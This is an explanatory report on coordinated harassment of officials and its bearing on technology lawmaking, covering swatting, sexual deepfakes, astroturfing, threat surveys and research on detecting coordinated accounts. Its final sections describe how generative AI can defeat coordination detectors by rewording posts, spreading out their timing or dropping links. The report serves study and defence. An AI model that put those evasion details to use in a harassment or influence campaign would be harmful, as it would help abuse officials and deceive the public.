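# Generative AI and coordinated harassment of officials as pressure on technology lawmaking

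## What is coordinated harassment of an official, and how does it differ from lawful pressure?

Coordinated harassment of an official is repeated or severe hostile conduct toward a person in public office by people or accounts that take directions, take payment or knowingly act together. In April 2026 a federal judge in Washington sentenced Thomasz Szabo, a Romanian, to four years in prison for organising a campaign of hoax emergency calls and bomb threats. The targets included at least 25 members of Congress or their relatives (Kunzelman, 2026, *Romanian man sentenced to prison for swatting spree*).

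In this report, officials are elected legislators and local officeholders, election administrators, and regulators. Many of them now write or enforce rules on artificial intelligence and online platforms, and people who want stricter rules have as much reason to pressure them as people who want none. Most of that pressure is ordinary politics. The worry about the rest is that fear of abuse will keep officials from lawful acts such as sponsoring a bill, which researchers call a chilling effect. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, is a newer worry because it makes abusive material easier to create.

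A threat is a statement that the speaker or someone else will physically harm the official, the official's family or their property. Harassment is broader and includes threats, stalking, sexual abuse and other hostile conduct that is either repeated or severe. A single insult falls outside this definition, although many surveys count insults. Doxxing means publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, so that others can reach them. In swatting, the method of Szabo's group, a caller uses such an address to falsely report violence in progress at the victim's home so that armed police rush there. The name comes from American police SWAT teams. The prosecutor quoted in the US Department of Justice's *Romanian Citizen Pleads Guilty to 'Swatting' Numerous Members of Congress* warned that such calls can end in serious injury or death.

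A sexual deepfake is a synthetic sexual image or video of a real person, made without their consent. Stephan (2025), in *A Weapon Against Women in Politics*, prefers the term "nonconsensual synthetic intimate imagery", which also covers fakes made with ordinary photo-editing software. The word "deepfake" dates from 2017, when a Reddit moderator set up a forum for fake sexual videos of female celebrities. Astroturfing means presenting an organised or paid campaign as spontaneous public opinion. It deceives officials about who is speaking, even when the messages are polite.

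### Coordinated and networked harassment

Coordination requires some link between the participants, such as an instruction, a payment or a shared plan, but networked harassment does not. People across the political spectrum engage in it. It usually starts when someone accuses the target of breaking a rule that an online community values, and an account with a large following repeats the accusation. Followers then write to the target on their own initiative. Many of them see their messages as deserved punishment, and each message also shows the rest of the community where its sender stands. The target may receive hundreds of messages in a day, although hardly anyone sends more than one. Targets often go quiet afterwards, so the community has enforced its rule.

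Julie Inman Grant, who heads Australia's online safety regulator, experienced something close to this pattern in 2024. Her office had taken the social media platform X to court, and X's owner, Elon Musk, called her the "censorship commissar" in a post to 196 million followers. She told the BBC for *'These aren't just words'* that an "avalanche of online abuse" followed, including death threats and the doxxing of her children. A post like that can set off a pile-on without instructing anyone to join in, which makes it hard to say how much responsibility its author bears.

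The law has the same difficulty. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, examined pile-ons in *Modernising Communications Offences* (2021), using the example of Jess Phillips, a member of Parliament who received messages from hundreds of people along the lines of "I would not rape you". The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 can already apply in some cases where the senders coordinate, though prosecutions seem to be rare. It is harder to apply to someone who merely notices a pile-on and joins in. The Commission wanted a general offence of sending harmful messages, under which such people could be prosecuted individually. It decided against a specific pile-on offence, partly because some pile-ons involve thousands of messages a minute, more than the police could realistically investigate.

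Platforms classify these campaigns by behaviour. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses "brigading" to mean working together to post or comment en masse to harass or silence others. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes the company's first takedown under that rule, which removed a network in Italy and France that had targeted doctors, journalists and elected officials. Meta linked the network to an anti-vaccination movement called V_V. Its members used a mixture of real, duplicate and fake accounts, so the rule applied because they acted together, whether or not they lied about who they were. Meta has a separate category, "coordinated inauthentic behavior", for networks "working together to mislead people using false identities" (Meta, 2026), and astroturfing on social media falls under it. A campaign can fit both categories, for instance when a group poses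 as citizens through fake accounts to abuse a legislator.

A platform may also act on coordinated messages that would be harmless on their own. In *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment* (2021), Facebook promised to remove coordinated mass harassment of people at heightened risk of offline harm, even where no single message broke a rule. Such a policy is hard to apply. In *Brigading & Mass Harassment* (2021), slides for an internal policy meeting, Facebook's staff called the concepts well defined but conceded that they had no broadly accepted way to detect or measure brigading. Researchers also disagree on the labels. Sarita Schoenebeck of the University of Michigan applies "networked" to attacks that somebody orchestrates, which is close to the opposite of the sense above.

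The two kinds look alike to the official reading the messages, who rarely has the evidence needed to tell them apart, such as chat logs or payment records. Prosecutors had such evidence in Szabo's case, and it pointed to a group with no policy aim. Szabo told an associate to choose targets from both parties because "we are not on any side", and the prosecutors wrote that swatting appealed to the group as entertainment. Coordinated harassment is therefore a form of pressure on lawmaking only if it is connected to something the official has done or might do in office.

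### From a letter to an assault

Pressure on officials runs along a scale. The table gives the usual legal position in a democracy; details differ from country to country.

| Step | What reaches the official | Usual legal position |
|---|---|---|
| A constituent's letter | One person's view, under that person's name | Lawful |
| Mass email campaign by real people | Many copies of one text, each from a willing sender | Lawful |
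| Lobbying and campaign spending | Meetings, draft bills, donations, advertisements | Lawful within disclosure and spending rules |
| Astroturfing with borrowed names | Messages from people who do not exist or never agreed | Mixed: hiding a sponsor is often lawful, while using a real person's name without permission can be fraud or impersonation |
| Personal abuse | Insults, slurs, sexual taunts | A single insult is usually lawful; a persistent course of abuse can be unlawful harassment |
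| Threats | Statements that someone will hurt the official or the official's family | Criminal if serious |
| Violence | Assault, arson, murder | Criminal |

Lawful pressure can be very angry or very well funded. On Resistbot, a service that lets people sign open letters to officials by text message, a letter titled *Tech CEO Threatening Our Lives* had 399 signatures when they were counted. Its signers tell US governors and state legislators that AI executives belong in jail for reckless endangerment. The language is fierce, but they are asking officials to enforce a law, which is a legitimate use of a petition. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have been trying to write state chatbot safety rules that exempt some of their own key products. This may well do more to shape a statute than any amount of abuse, but it is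 still lobbying, because legislators can reject a company's draft without fearing for their families.

Personal abuse is the hardest conduct to classify as either harassment or lawful pressure. European human rights law protects offensive speech, and any restriction must be set out in clear rules and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The Law Commission therefore proposed to leave merely offensive messages alone and to punish those likely to cause "serious distress", provided that the sender intended the harm and had no reasonable excuse. Courts would have had to consider whether the message was meant as a contribution to a matter of public interest, which is an important question when the recipient is a politician. The Commission proposed a separate offence for threats of serious injury, rape or serious financial harm, although threats of financial harm fall outside the definition given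 earlier. It was also worried about criminalising too much speech, and cited the prosecution of a man who had joked on Twitter about blowing up an airport.

The number of messages an official receives is a poor guide to whether they are lawful. Ten thousand polite emails can overwhelm a small office and still be legal. Troy Lamont Rishell of York, Pennsylvania, was sentenced in May 2026 to a year and a day in prison for eight voicemails in which he threatened to assault and murder a congressman, according to the US Department of Justice's *York County Man Sentenced to 12 Months and One Day in Prison* (2026). Coordination doesn't settle the question either, because a coordinated campaign can be entirely legal and a threat can be a serious crime even when, as in this case, it comes from one man.

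Any figure for the abuse of officials depends on which acts are counted. Ramachandran, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Intimidation of State and Local Officeholders*, asked American state legislators separately about insults, harassment, threats and physical attacks; 43 per cent reported threats, but 89 per cent reported abuse of some kind. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, counts insults and false stories as forms of violence. On that basis, Bergia and Weinberg (2026), in *When the public turns hostile*, reported that 71 per cent of the parliamentarians who answered had experienced violence from the public. They acknowledge that the measured extent depends on the definition. A broad count is useful because a daily stream of insults wears people down, but it doesn't show how many legislators have reason to fear for their safety, and it risks grouping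 rude critics with criminals.

### Legislators, election officials and regulators

Legislators cast recorded votes, put their names on bills and run for re-election. Anyone who wants to stop a bill can find out whom to press and when the vote will happen. The parliamentarians in Bergia and Weinberg's study reported that elections, high-profile debates and polarising issues often set off online abuse. Legislators also have to stay reachable, which exposes the staff who answer their phones. One state legislator told Ramachandran and colleagues of being more concerned about district office staff, because they were "more on the ground". In the most extreme cases, two British members of Parliament were murdered while doing constituency work, Jo Cox in 2016 and David Amess in 2021.

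Election officials register voters, run polling places and count ballots. They apply laws rather than write them, so hostility toward them tends to concern election results and cluster around elections. Some are elected and others are civil servants, and few have any say over technology policy. Evidence about them helps explain how threats affect public servants, but it does not transfer directly to a legislator weighing an AI bill. The surveys by Ramachandran and colleagues cover elected officeholders but not election administrators, so those findings do not transfer directly to election officials either.

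Regulators are appointed. The Australian government, for example, reappointed Inman Grant for another five-year term, according to eSafety, the agency she leads. Voters cannot remove a regulator, and a company that objects to a decision has to go to court or to the government. Yet a dispute is often identified with the regulator personally, as the quarrel with X was with Inman Grant. In one threat, she was told to leave her job within three days, she said in a radio interview cited in Silicon UK's *Australian Official Received Death Threats After Musk Criticism*. This harassment included an explicit demand about public office, which Szabo's hoaxes did not.

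Governments can single out regulators as well. In December 2025 the US State Department imposed visa restrictions on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and on several campaigners against online hate and disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of organising efforts to make American platforms punish American viewpoints. Kaye (2026) rejects this charge as false in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters*. A visa restriction is an act of state and not harassment in the sense used here, but it personally penalises someone for having held a regulatory post, which voting against a legislator does not do.

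### What generative AI makes cheaper

Generative AI is a concern first because it lowers the cost of writing many different messages. Organisers of a letter campaign used to choose between sending the same text ten thousand times, which costs almost nothing but which an official's staff will recognise as a form letter, and paying people to write different ones. A language model removes most of that trade-off, because the ten-thousandth variation costs about as little as the second. The same is true of abusive messages. A model can work an official's voting record, home town or children's school into each one, if someone supplies the details and the model does not refuse.

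The larger change with images is in the skill required. Making a convincing fake nude once took practice with editing software. Nudification tools can now make one from just an ordinary photograph, and Stephan describes bots on the messaging service Telegram that do so within minutes. Many such services run on freely available models. Stephan cites a count of more than 34,000 variants of deepfake models, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since 2022. Voice cloning, which imitates a particular person's speech, needs a recording of that person, and public archives hold hours of recordings of most legislators.

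The argument is weaker where harassment already took little effort. Alan Filion, an associate of Szabo's who was under 18 at the time, made about 375 swatting calls in less than a year and a half, and another member of the group boasted of making more than 25 in a day. Someone who can make that many calls with a telephone has little need for a better tool. People also still use older methods to fake images. At least 21 of the 100 sexual fakes of public officials that Stephan collected involved traditional editing, such as Photoshop.

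Easily produced content still has to reach its target, and on social media this takes accounts that the platform has not yet blocked. Generative AI does not supply those accounts by itself, but other people do. Meta's 2026 report describes some 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, which the company believes someone was probably storing until they were old enough to be useful. A would-be harasser with a language model but no accounts can still write to an official's public email address, where a platform's rules do not apply and a staff member has to open the message.

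## How many officials are threatened or harassed?

In recent American surveys, 43 per cent of state legislators, 18 per cent of local officeholders and 14 per cent of local election officials reported threats. The figures cannot be used to rank the three jobs by danger, because the legislators reported on two or three years and the local officeholders on three months, while the figure for election officials covers no stated period. Fewer than one in ten of those invited answered each survey. Threats are clearly common in American public life, but the true rate for each group is unknown.

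### State legislators and local officeholders

The legislators' figure comes from an online questionnaire that Ramachandran and colleagues sent to all 7,558 state legislators between August and November 2023. The 354 who completed it ticked each kind of abuse they had experienced "while serving in or campaigning for your current term in office". The questionnaire defined each kind, and its definition of a threat included both explicit and implicit threats. Equal numbers of legislators reported harassment and threats, 4 per cent reported physical attacks, and 8 per cent said that someone with a weapon had intimidated them. Overall, 89 per cent reported some form of abuse, but the figure falls to 59 per cent when insults are excluded.

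Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge that legislators who had experienced hostility may have been more likely to respond. They weighted the replies by party, gender, region and several other characteristics, which raised the share reporting threats from 38 to 43 per cent. Weighting can correct for having too few Republicans in the sample, for example, but not for having too many people who responded because they had been threatened. Regardless of who did not respond, roughly 135 sitting legislators reported threats.

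The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton University project that tracks political violence in the United States, and CivicPulse, a nonprofit survey provider, surveyed local elected officials about threats and harassment. Ramachandran and colleagues pooled five rounds of the survey, from August 2022 to October 2023. The 1,744 respondents held elected office in townships, counties and municipalities of at least 1,000 people, and 5 to 7 per cent of those invited answered each round. Asked about "the last three months or so", without detailed definitions, 49 per cent reported insults, 36 per cent harassment, 18 per cent threats and 1 per cent a physical attack. The published study's introduction gives the period for the 18 per cent as the past year and a half, about the length of the fieldwork, but the question and the results table both specify three months.

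A three-month rate can understate the yearly rate. The yearly share would still be 18 per cent if the same local officeholders received threats every quarter, but about 55 per cent if threats fell on officeholders at random each quarter. The actual share is presumably somewhere in between, so local officeholders may be no safer than state legislators.

The Bridging Divides Initiative also keeps a dataset of individual incidents, which had more than 2,000 entries by early 2026. The dataset counts events rather than people, and it must miss most events. By its December update, the initiative had recorded 550 events nationwide for 2025, but about 300 of the 1,744 people in the pooled survey reported threats from a single three-month period.

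### National parliaments

Bergia and Weinberg's finding that 71 per cent of parliamentarians had experienced violence from the public combines two surveys. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *New IPU report*, a press release, describes "a broad survey of 519 MPs globally" alongside case studies of five countries, but the 519 includes the MPs in the case studies. Only 115 answered the worldwide survey. The other 404 were members of the parliaments of Argentina, Benin, Italy, Malaysia and the Netherlands. They reported on the past year, whereas the 115 reported on their whole careers, so the combined percentage does not cover a single period.

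The worldwide part of Bergia and Weinberg's study is also the weaker one. They invited 3,390 current and former parliamentarians, picked at random from a database, and 115 (about 3 per cent) replied. Of these, 76 reported experiencing violence, defined broadly to include insults. Nineteen reported threats online and 26 offline.

Argentina provides better evidence, because 159 of the 329 members of its Congress answered, about ten times the response rate of the American state legislators. Seventy-seven per cent reported online violence in the past year, including 72 per cent who reported insults and 23 per cent who reported threats. Offline, 16 per cent reported threats and 2.5 per cent a physical assault. A substantial minority reported threats even though almost half the legislature answered, which makes it less likely that the high American figures are due only to who replied. However,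 Argentina has its own political conflicts, and rates vary widely even among the five parliaments. Forty-six per cent of respondents in Benin reported offline violence, compared with 17 per cent in the Netherlands, where only 46 members answered.

Earlier surveys differ even more. In the studies Bergia and Weinberg reviewed, between 30 and 98 per cent of parliamentarians had experienced some form of aggression. The highest figure is the share of 54 surveyed members of New Zealand's parliament who reported harassment on social media; 40 per cent of the 54 reported threats of physical violence there. The percentage is much smaller when researchers count messages instead of people. In a study the review covers, Ward and McLoughlin analysed 270,000 tweets from two months of the Brexit debate and classed 2.57 per cent as abusive or hateful. Both kinds of figure can be right, because a politician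 who receives thousands of messages will see some abuse even if nearly all of them are civil.

### Election officials

The Brennan Center for Justice, the policy institute at New York University that published the study by Ramachandran and colleagues, also surveys local election officials. For its *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026), it emailed 8,760 officials between 27 January and 26 February 2026 and received 834 replies. Thirty-two per cent of respondents said they had experienced threats, harassment or abuse because of their job. The Brennan Center defined abuse as demeaning or offensive comments and actions, the same wording Ramachandran and colleagues used to define insults. The closest comparison for state legislators is therefore the 89 per cent who reported abuse of any kind, not the 43 per cent who reported threats.

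The Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026) reports that 14 per cent of respondents had been threatened. Of these, 65 per cent had received a threat in person, most often at the office. About 9 per cent of all respondents had therefore faced a kind of abuse that requires no technology.

The table compares the surveys with usable figures for threats.

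| Group | Who answered | Period covered | Reported threats | Reported any abuse, including insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state legislators, 2023 | 354 of 7,558 | Current term and preceding campaign | 43% | 89% |
| US local officeholders, 2022–2023 | 1,744 people; 5–7% of those invited to each round | Last three months | 18% | 52% |
| Members of Argentina's Congress, 2024–2025 | 159 of 329 | Last year | 23% online, 16% offline | 77% online, 31% offline |
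| US local election officials, 2026 | 834 of 8,760 | Not stated | 14% | 32% |

### Which groups face more abuse than before

The steepest increase in official figures is for Congress. The U.S. Capitol Police, who protect its members, investigated 3,939 threat assessment cases in 2017 and 9,625 in 2021, according to *USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2024* (2025). The number fell to 7,501 in 2022 and rose to 9,474 in 2024. *USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2025* (2026) reports a further 58 per cent increase in 2025, to 14,938. The force had said that cases usually increase in election years, but they fell in 2022, which was an election year, and rose in 2025, which was not.

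Cases include more than threats. The 2025 total covers "concerning statements, behaviors, and communications" directed against members, their families, their staff and the Capitol complex. The release for 2024 used a narrower description, covering concerning statements and direct threats, and did not mention the buildings. The police also opened a round-the-clock centre for reports in 2024, and one of their officials said that outreach to congressional offices was increasing reporting. Some of the jump in 2025 therefore probably comes from better reporting, and perhaps from a broader definition of a case.

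A single sender can also raise the total. In October 2026 dozens of members of Congress received envelopes containing white powder, as did election offices around the country. Heller (2026), in *Security official warns of more suspicious letters to lawmakers*, reported that none of the letters to Congress had proved hazardous by 19 October. If the police open a case for each envelope, one mailing will add dozens to the total for 2026. That total has not yet been published, and other federal figures are a poor substitute. ABC News' *Off the charts* (2026) reported 10,000 threat-related cases by late July, but these concerned people the Secret Service protects, such as the president.

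Still, other evidence suggests that hostility toward federal politicians has really grown. *Tick tock traitor* (Doctor, Keneally and Zoschak, 2026) found more than three times as much violent rhetoric about leading American officials in 2025 as in 2021 across X, Reddit, YouTube and thousands of forums. Capitol Police cases rose by 55 per cent over the same years. A CBS News investigation, summarised in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The price of public life*, found that federal prosecutors charged 126 people in 2025 with threatening government figures, more than triple the number a decade earlier. The number of charges depends on prosecutors' priorities as well as on threats, but unlike the number of police cases, it does not rise merely because an office forwards more emails to the police.

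The two Princeton series on local officeholders show different trends. The survey, which had completed 13 rounds with more than 6,500 respondents by early 2026, shows what the Bridging Divides Initiative calls a "persistent high baseline since 2022". Officials reported about as much hostility in the third quarter of 2025 as in the second. The incident counts, however, have risen. *Strategies to Protect Local Elected Officials* (Midthun and Spear, 2026) cites a 2024 count 14 per cent higher than in 2023 and 74 per cent higher than in 2022, and the Bridging Divides Initiative counted 9 per cent more incidents in the first half of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. Both series could be accurate. Officials who are already targets may be receiving more threats, which would raise the number of incidents without changing the share of respondents who report hostility. Researchers may also have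 become better at finding incidents.

The monthly incident figures are less useful because they rise and fall with the news and early counts are incomplete. Incidents spiked after the shooting of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, and the Bridging Divides Initiative then recorded a fall to 25 in October. Its December update listed 14 events for December but added 40 to the dataset, so about two thirds of the new entries were from earlier months. The initiative's *Threats and Harassment Dataset* (2026) lists 15 events for March 2026, fewer than in February, but later additions could shrink or reverse that drop.

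Election officials are the only group whose reports of abuse have recently fallen. The share reporting threats, harassment or abuse was 30 per cent in April 2023, 38 per cent in 2025 and 32 per cent in early 2026. With about 850 respondents in each of the last two surveys, chance alone would not usually produce a six-point drop. But the drop may not mean the job has become safer. The question as reported sets no time limit, so replacing a veteran of the 2020 election with a newcomer can lower the percentage even if callers are just as abusive. The latest survey also ended before the powder letters and more than eight months before the November 2026 midterms.

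There is no comparable series for state legislators. Of those who had experienced hostility, 38 per cent told Ramachandran and colleagues that it had become more frequent since they first took office, while 16 per cent said it had become less frequent. These answers rely on memory, and the increase may partly reflect legislators' profiles, which usually rise with time in office. Most parliamentarians in the Inter-Parliamentary Union's study also believed that violence had increased, including 79 per cent in Argentina. Repeated surveys are better evidence than recollection. Bergia and Weinberg cite two from Norway, in which the share of national politicians reporting online harassment rose from 37.8 per cent in 2013 to 52.5 per cent in 2017.

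New York Times reporters used police logs, court documents and records requests to identify thousands of violent threats against elected officials between 2024 and August 2026, according to Political Wire's *Elected Officials Report Surge in Death Threats* (2026). In dozens of interviews, officeholders told them the problem was getting worse. The threats reached every level of government, but without a figure for earlier years, the total does not show how fast they are increasing.

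### Women and minority officials

Among American local officeholders, women report more of nearly every kind of abuse than men do. In the pooled survey, 23 per cent of women and 16 per cent of men reported threats in the previous three months, and 43 per cent of women and 32 per cent of men reported harassment. Twenty-five per cent of officeholders of colour reported threats, compared with 18 per cent of white officeholders. Midthun and Spear, who work for a network of mayors, similarly write that women mayors and mayors of colour described the most frequent and pervasive harassment.

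Among state legislators, the gender pattern is reversed, with 46 per cent of men reporting threats compared with 35 per cent of women. There was almost no difference by race. Ramachandran and colleagues point out that legislators reported only whether they had been threatened in the past three years, not how often, whereas repeated three-month surveys give frequent targets more chances to be counted. This could hide a gap between women and men, but it does not explain why the figure for men was 11 points higher. The sample is small, and the researchers used a lenient significance test that one in ten comparisons would pass even if the groups did not differ. The result may be due to chance, but it counts against any simple claim that women in office always receive more threats.

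The content of the abuse differs between groups more consistently than the amount does. Twenty-two per cent of women legislators and 7 per cent of men had received hostile comments about their gender, and women were nearly four times as likely as men to have experienced sexual abuse or harassment. Fifty-five per cent of legislators of colour and 17 per cent of white legislators reported hostility about their race or ethnicity.

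The international results are similarly mixed. In the five countries, 76 per cent of women and 68 per cent of men reported violence from the public, but in the worldwide survey men reported it slightly more often. Men also reported more offline violence than women in that survey (22 per cent to 15 per cent). In Argentina, women were more exposed online and men offline, but only the online difference was statistically significant.

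Bergia and Weinberg found a wider gap for members of historically disadvantaged groups. In the worldwide survey, 44 of the 52 parliamentarians who placed themselves in such a group had experienced violence, compared with about half of the rest. Respondents could count themselves as disadvantaged because of gender, religion, disability or social background, among other grounds, and 36 of the 52 were women, so this is not a measure of race. Cause and effect could also run both ways, since someone abused about their identity may be more inclined to describe their group as disadvantaged.

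Hostility also varies by party, though neither party receives more of it in every study. In the Princeton survey of local officials in late 2025, Democrats reported more hostility than their counterparts. In the online posts about leading national figures that Doctor and colleagues collected, Republicans received 33 per cent more violent threats than Democrats. ISD (2026), the research institute that published the study, singles out President Trump as a target.

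### Regulators, technology policy and AI-made material

None of these surveys covers regulators. The nearest substitute is The Impact Project's dataset of threats against public servants, described in Nextgov's *Threats against public servants increased over 35 times* (2025). Federal officials account for half of the incidents since 2015 and local employees for about a third, but the most frequent targets include judges, police and military officials as well as politicians and election workers. The reported 35-fold increase in a decade is hard to reconcile with the Capitol Police figures, which nearly quadrupled between 2017 and 2025. More thorough recording probably explains part of the 35-fold increase.

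The surveys also do not count abuse made with AI. The questionnaire for local officeholders asked whether people had been threatened "verbally, in writing, or online", so a call using a cloned voice would be counted with ordinary phone calls. Among the election officials, 63 per cent worried that AI would make their job more difficult or dangerous, but the published results do not show how many had already received abuse made with AI. Bergia and Weinberg came closest by asking about the circulation of sexual images, which one of the 159 Argentine respondents and four of the 115 worldwide reported. That category does not distinguish real images from fakes.

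Abuse over technology policy is just as hard to isolate. Eighty-seven per cent of state legislators told Ramachandran and colleagues that they had experienced abuse related to their policy positions. But "your policy positions" was a single option on the form, so a legislator threatened over a chatbot bill would have ticked the same box as one threatened over abortion.

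## How much of the abuse is organised?

Few researchers have tried to measure how much of the abuse of officials is organised, and their results do not support a general figure. The study that came closest, on Finnish government ministers in 2020, found very little coordination behind almost 25,000 abusive tweets. Police, platforms and journalists have exposed individual campaigns, often with evidence that outside researchers cannot get.

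### How researchers infer coordination

Researchers who cannot read private messages look for accounts whose public behaviour is too similar to be coincidence. The usual signs are identical or near-identical wording, the same links or hashtags, and posts within moments of each other. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) linked two Twitter accounts if, for example, they posted the same text or mentioned the same person within one minute. New accounts are another sign. *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations* (Pote, Elmas and colleagues, 2024) studied state-linked campaigns that flooded people's tweets with replies. The median campaign account was about four months old, compared with two years for the other accounts replying to the same tweets.

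In *The influence of coordinated behavior on toxicity*, Loru, Cinelli and colleagues (2023) searched 11 million tweets from the month before the British general election of December 2019 for accounts that kept retweeting the same posts. Their method turns this sign of coordination into a score.

1. They selected the 1 per cent of accounts that retweeted most, 10,782 in all.
2. They listed the posts each account had retweeted and gave more weight to posts that few others had shared. Two accounts that share a famous post may have nothing else in common, but it is harder to explain why two accounts share the same fifty obscure ones.
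3. They compared every pair of lists, treating each weighted list as a vector and taking the cosine of the angle between the two. The result is 0 if the accounts shared none of the same posts and 1 if their weighted lists match in proportion.
4. They joined similar accounts into a network and kept only the statistically significant links, of which there were 276,775.
5. They removed the links in order, starting with the weakest. The longer an account stayed connected to any other, the higher its coordination score, on a scale from 0 to 1.
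6. They called an account coordinated if its score was above the median, which was about 0.8.

The last step would label about half of the selected accounts as coordinated in any dataset, so the method can rank accounts but cannot show how common coordination is.

The method also has no step for checking whether anyone told the accounts to act together. Suppose a celebrity posts a dozen attacks on a legislator in one evening and 500 followers retweet most of them. The followers' lists of retweets will overlap, so their accounts will score highly even if they have never spoken to each other. The weighting in step 2 reduces this problem when millions of people share the posts, but much less when a small, devoted audience does. Loru and colleagues had to remove 12 obvious false positives by hand, including the accounts of the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn, the Conservative Party and BBC News.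 They explained that other users had acted in step with these accounts, or that the accounts had openly coordinated among themselves. The users who attacked Julie Inman Grant after Elon Musk's post could cause the same kind of error.

Methods based on timing can also mistake ordinary communities for organised campaigns. Vargas and colleagues trained a classifier on ten state-linked campaigns and four ordinary communities, two of which were the US Congress and the UK Parliament. Its most frequent false alarms included days when members of Congress reacted to the 2019 State of the Union address and days when British MPs marked Remembrance Sunday. On campaigns it had not seen before, the best version caught 88 per cent of campaign activity, but only 60 per cent of its alarms were correct. A quarter of its training examples came from campaigns, which are presumably much rarer on a real platform,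 so a larger share of its alarms there would be false.

According to *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), detectors of automated accounts, or bots, often have inflated test scores because researchers compare bots with randomly chosen users. A harder test would compare bots with real people who post as often.

### What studies of politicians found

*Abuse of Power* (Van Sant, Fredheim and Bergmanis-Korāts, 2021) reported very low levels of coordination in the abuse of Finnish ministers on Twitter, although its subtitle refers to "coordinated online harassment". The researchers collected more than 350,000 tweets that mentioned ministers between March and July 2020. A language model trained on about 2,000 hand-labelled Finnish tweets classed 24,885 of the collected tweets as abusive. Automated accounts sent only 2.5 per cent of the abusive tweets. Because people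 can coordinate without bots, the researchers also compared accounts' posting patterns, contacts and subjects, but they gave no percentage for coordination.

Much of the abuse came from persistent individuals. One user sent 520 messages in 138 days, 199 of them abusive, and the next three most prolific abusers also averaged more than one abusive message a day. Their posting patterns showed no sign of automation, a shared operator or an agreement between them, and the four were not a crowd reacting to a famous account.

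However, the network map the researchers used to find groups left out more than 500 accounts that sent abuse to politicians and did little on Twitter except address other users. They were missing because they did not retweet, share links or use hashtags. About 70 per cent of such accounts were anonymous, and roughly 30 per cent had been set up that year. Van Sant and colleagues considered them suspicious but could not tell who ran them. Finland may also be unusually free of manipulation. Bots were about five times as common in the English and Russian conversations about NATO that the same team monitored.

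Pote and colleagues studied 43 sets of accounts that Twitter had suspended and linked to states. They counted a tweet as attacked if at least five of these accounts had replied to it. The median attacked tweet received eight such replies, although 54 tweets received more than 1,000. In the sample used to train their detector, campaign accounts made up less than 1 per cent of everyone who replied to the attacked tweets. That share does not measure how much of the abuse was organised, because some campaign replies were supportive, replies from other accounts could be friendly or hostile, and some of those other accounts may have belonged to campaigns that Twitter had missed.

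Coordination is also a poor indicator of abuse. Loru and colleagues used software to score how rude or disrespectful each tweet was, and found that coordinated accounts generally spread less toxic material than other users. Their original posts were slightly more toxic than other people's, but much of their activity was retweeting. The study covered election talk in general rather than messages to politicians. Still, it suggests that many of the most closely coordinated accounts were campaigning, which is lawful.

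The three studies prove that abuse was directed in particular cases, but not that most of the abuse officials receive is. The rest could still be organised, since a private group can agree on a target and leave the wording and timing to its members. All three studies use Twitter data from 2021 or earlier, before language models were widely available.

### Who organises the campaigns

States are the best-documented organisers, partly because Twitter published data about them. The campaigns Pote and colleagues examined included one that earlier researchers had traced to Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. It supported the Egyptian and Saudi governments and criticised Qatar, Turkey and Iran. Its 372 targets, most of them from outside Egypt, included 67 news organisations, 52 journalists and 29 state officials.

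Campaigns can also serve a party. Pote and colleagues describe a network that promoted Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, and his Serbian Progressive Party. It flooded opponents' posts with negative comments to make them look unpopular. Its 1,175 targets, the most of any campaign in the data, included 99 state officials and 43 politicians.

In the Netherlands, the organisers were legislators. In October 2025, the month of a general election, the newspaper de Volkskrant reported that Maikel Boon and Patrick Crijns, MPs for the far-right PVV, had been secretly running a Facebook page that published AI-made images of Frans Timmermans, leader of the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. One image from July showed two policemen leading Timmermans away in handcuffs, according to DutchNews.nl's *GroenLinks-PvdA reports PVV MPs over Timmermans AI threats* (2025). It drew more than 800 likes and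 at least ten death threats, such as "Hang him". Other images showed him stealing money from white people to give to refugees, according to Universiteit Leiden's *Spreading fake AI-generated images of Frans Timmermans is slander* (2025).

The page disappeared shortly after de Volkskrant approached the two MPs. GroenLinks-PvdA reported the MPs to the police, and Bart Schermer, a privacy expert, said they could face two years in prison for slander. The PVV's leader, Geert Wilders, had himself reposted material from the page. He apologised to Timmermans but announced no measures against the MPs.

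The page was coordinated, since two people knowingly ran it together. The death threats are better described as networked harassment. A constitutional law professor accused the MPs of provoking and allowing them, not of asking for them. Software that looks for many accounts acting in step would not have flagged one popular page, and it took reporters to find out who was behind it.

Ideological communities organise campaigns too. The anti-vaccination network V_V, which Meta removed in 2021, targeted elected officials, among others. Pote and colleagues also cite a hate-speech campaign against Mehreen Faruqi, Australia's first female Muslim senator, as an example of harassment through coordinated replies, but they do not say who organised it.

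*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a market in which private sellers offer similar services, from fake popularity to complete influence operations, at "remarkably low costs". The paper does not name a firm that was hired to abuse an official, so it shows that such a campaign is easy to buy but does not show that anyone has bought one.

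### What AI agents could change

Generative AI can remove the signs of coordination that are easiest to check. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, planted invented campaigns among real posts from up to 195 Telegram channels that covered the wars in the Middle East. A search for identical text found all the copy-and-paste campaigns, but did no better than chance once a language model had reworded each post. A check on posting times failed when the posts were spread over six hours, and a check for shared links failed when the posts left out the link.

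Software that compared the meaning of posts did much better. It found every campaign whose channels each posted the message four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But when the channels posted only once a day and the message contained no distinctive names, at most one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

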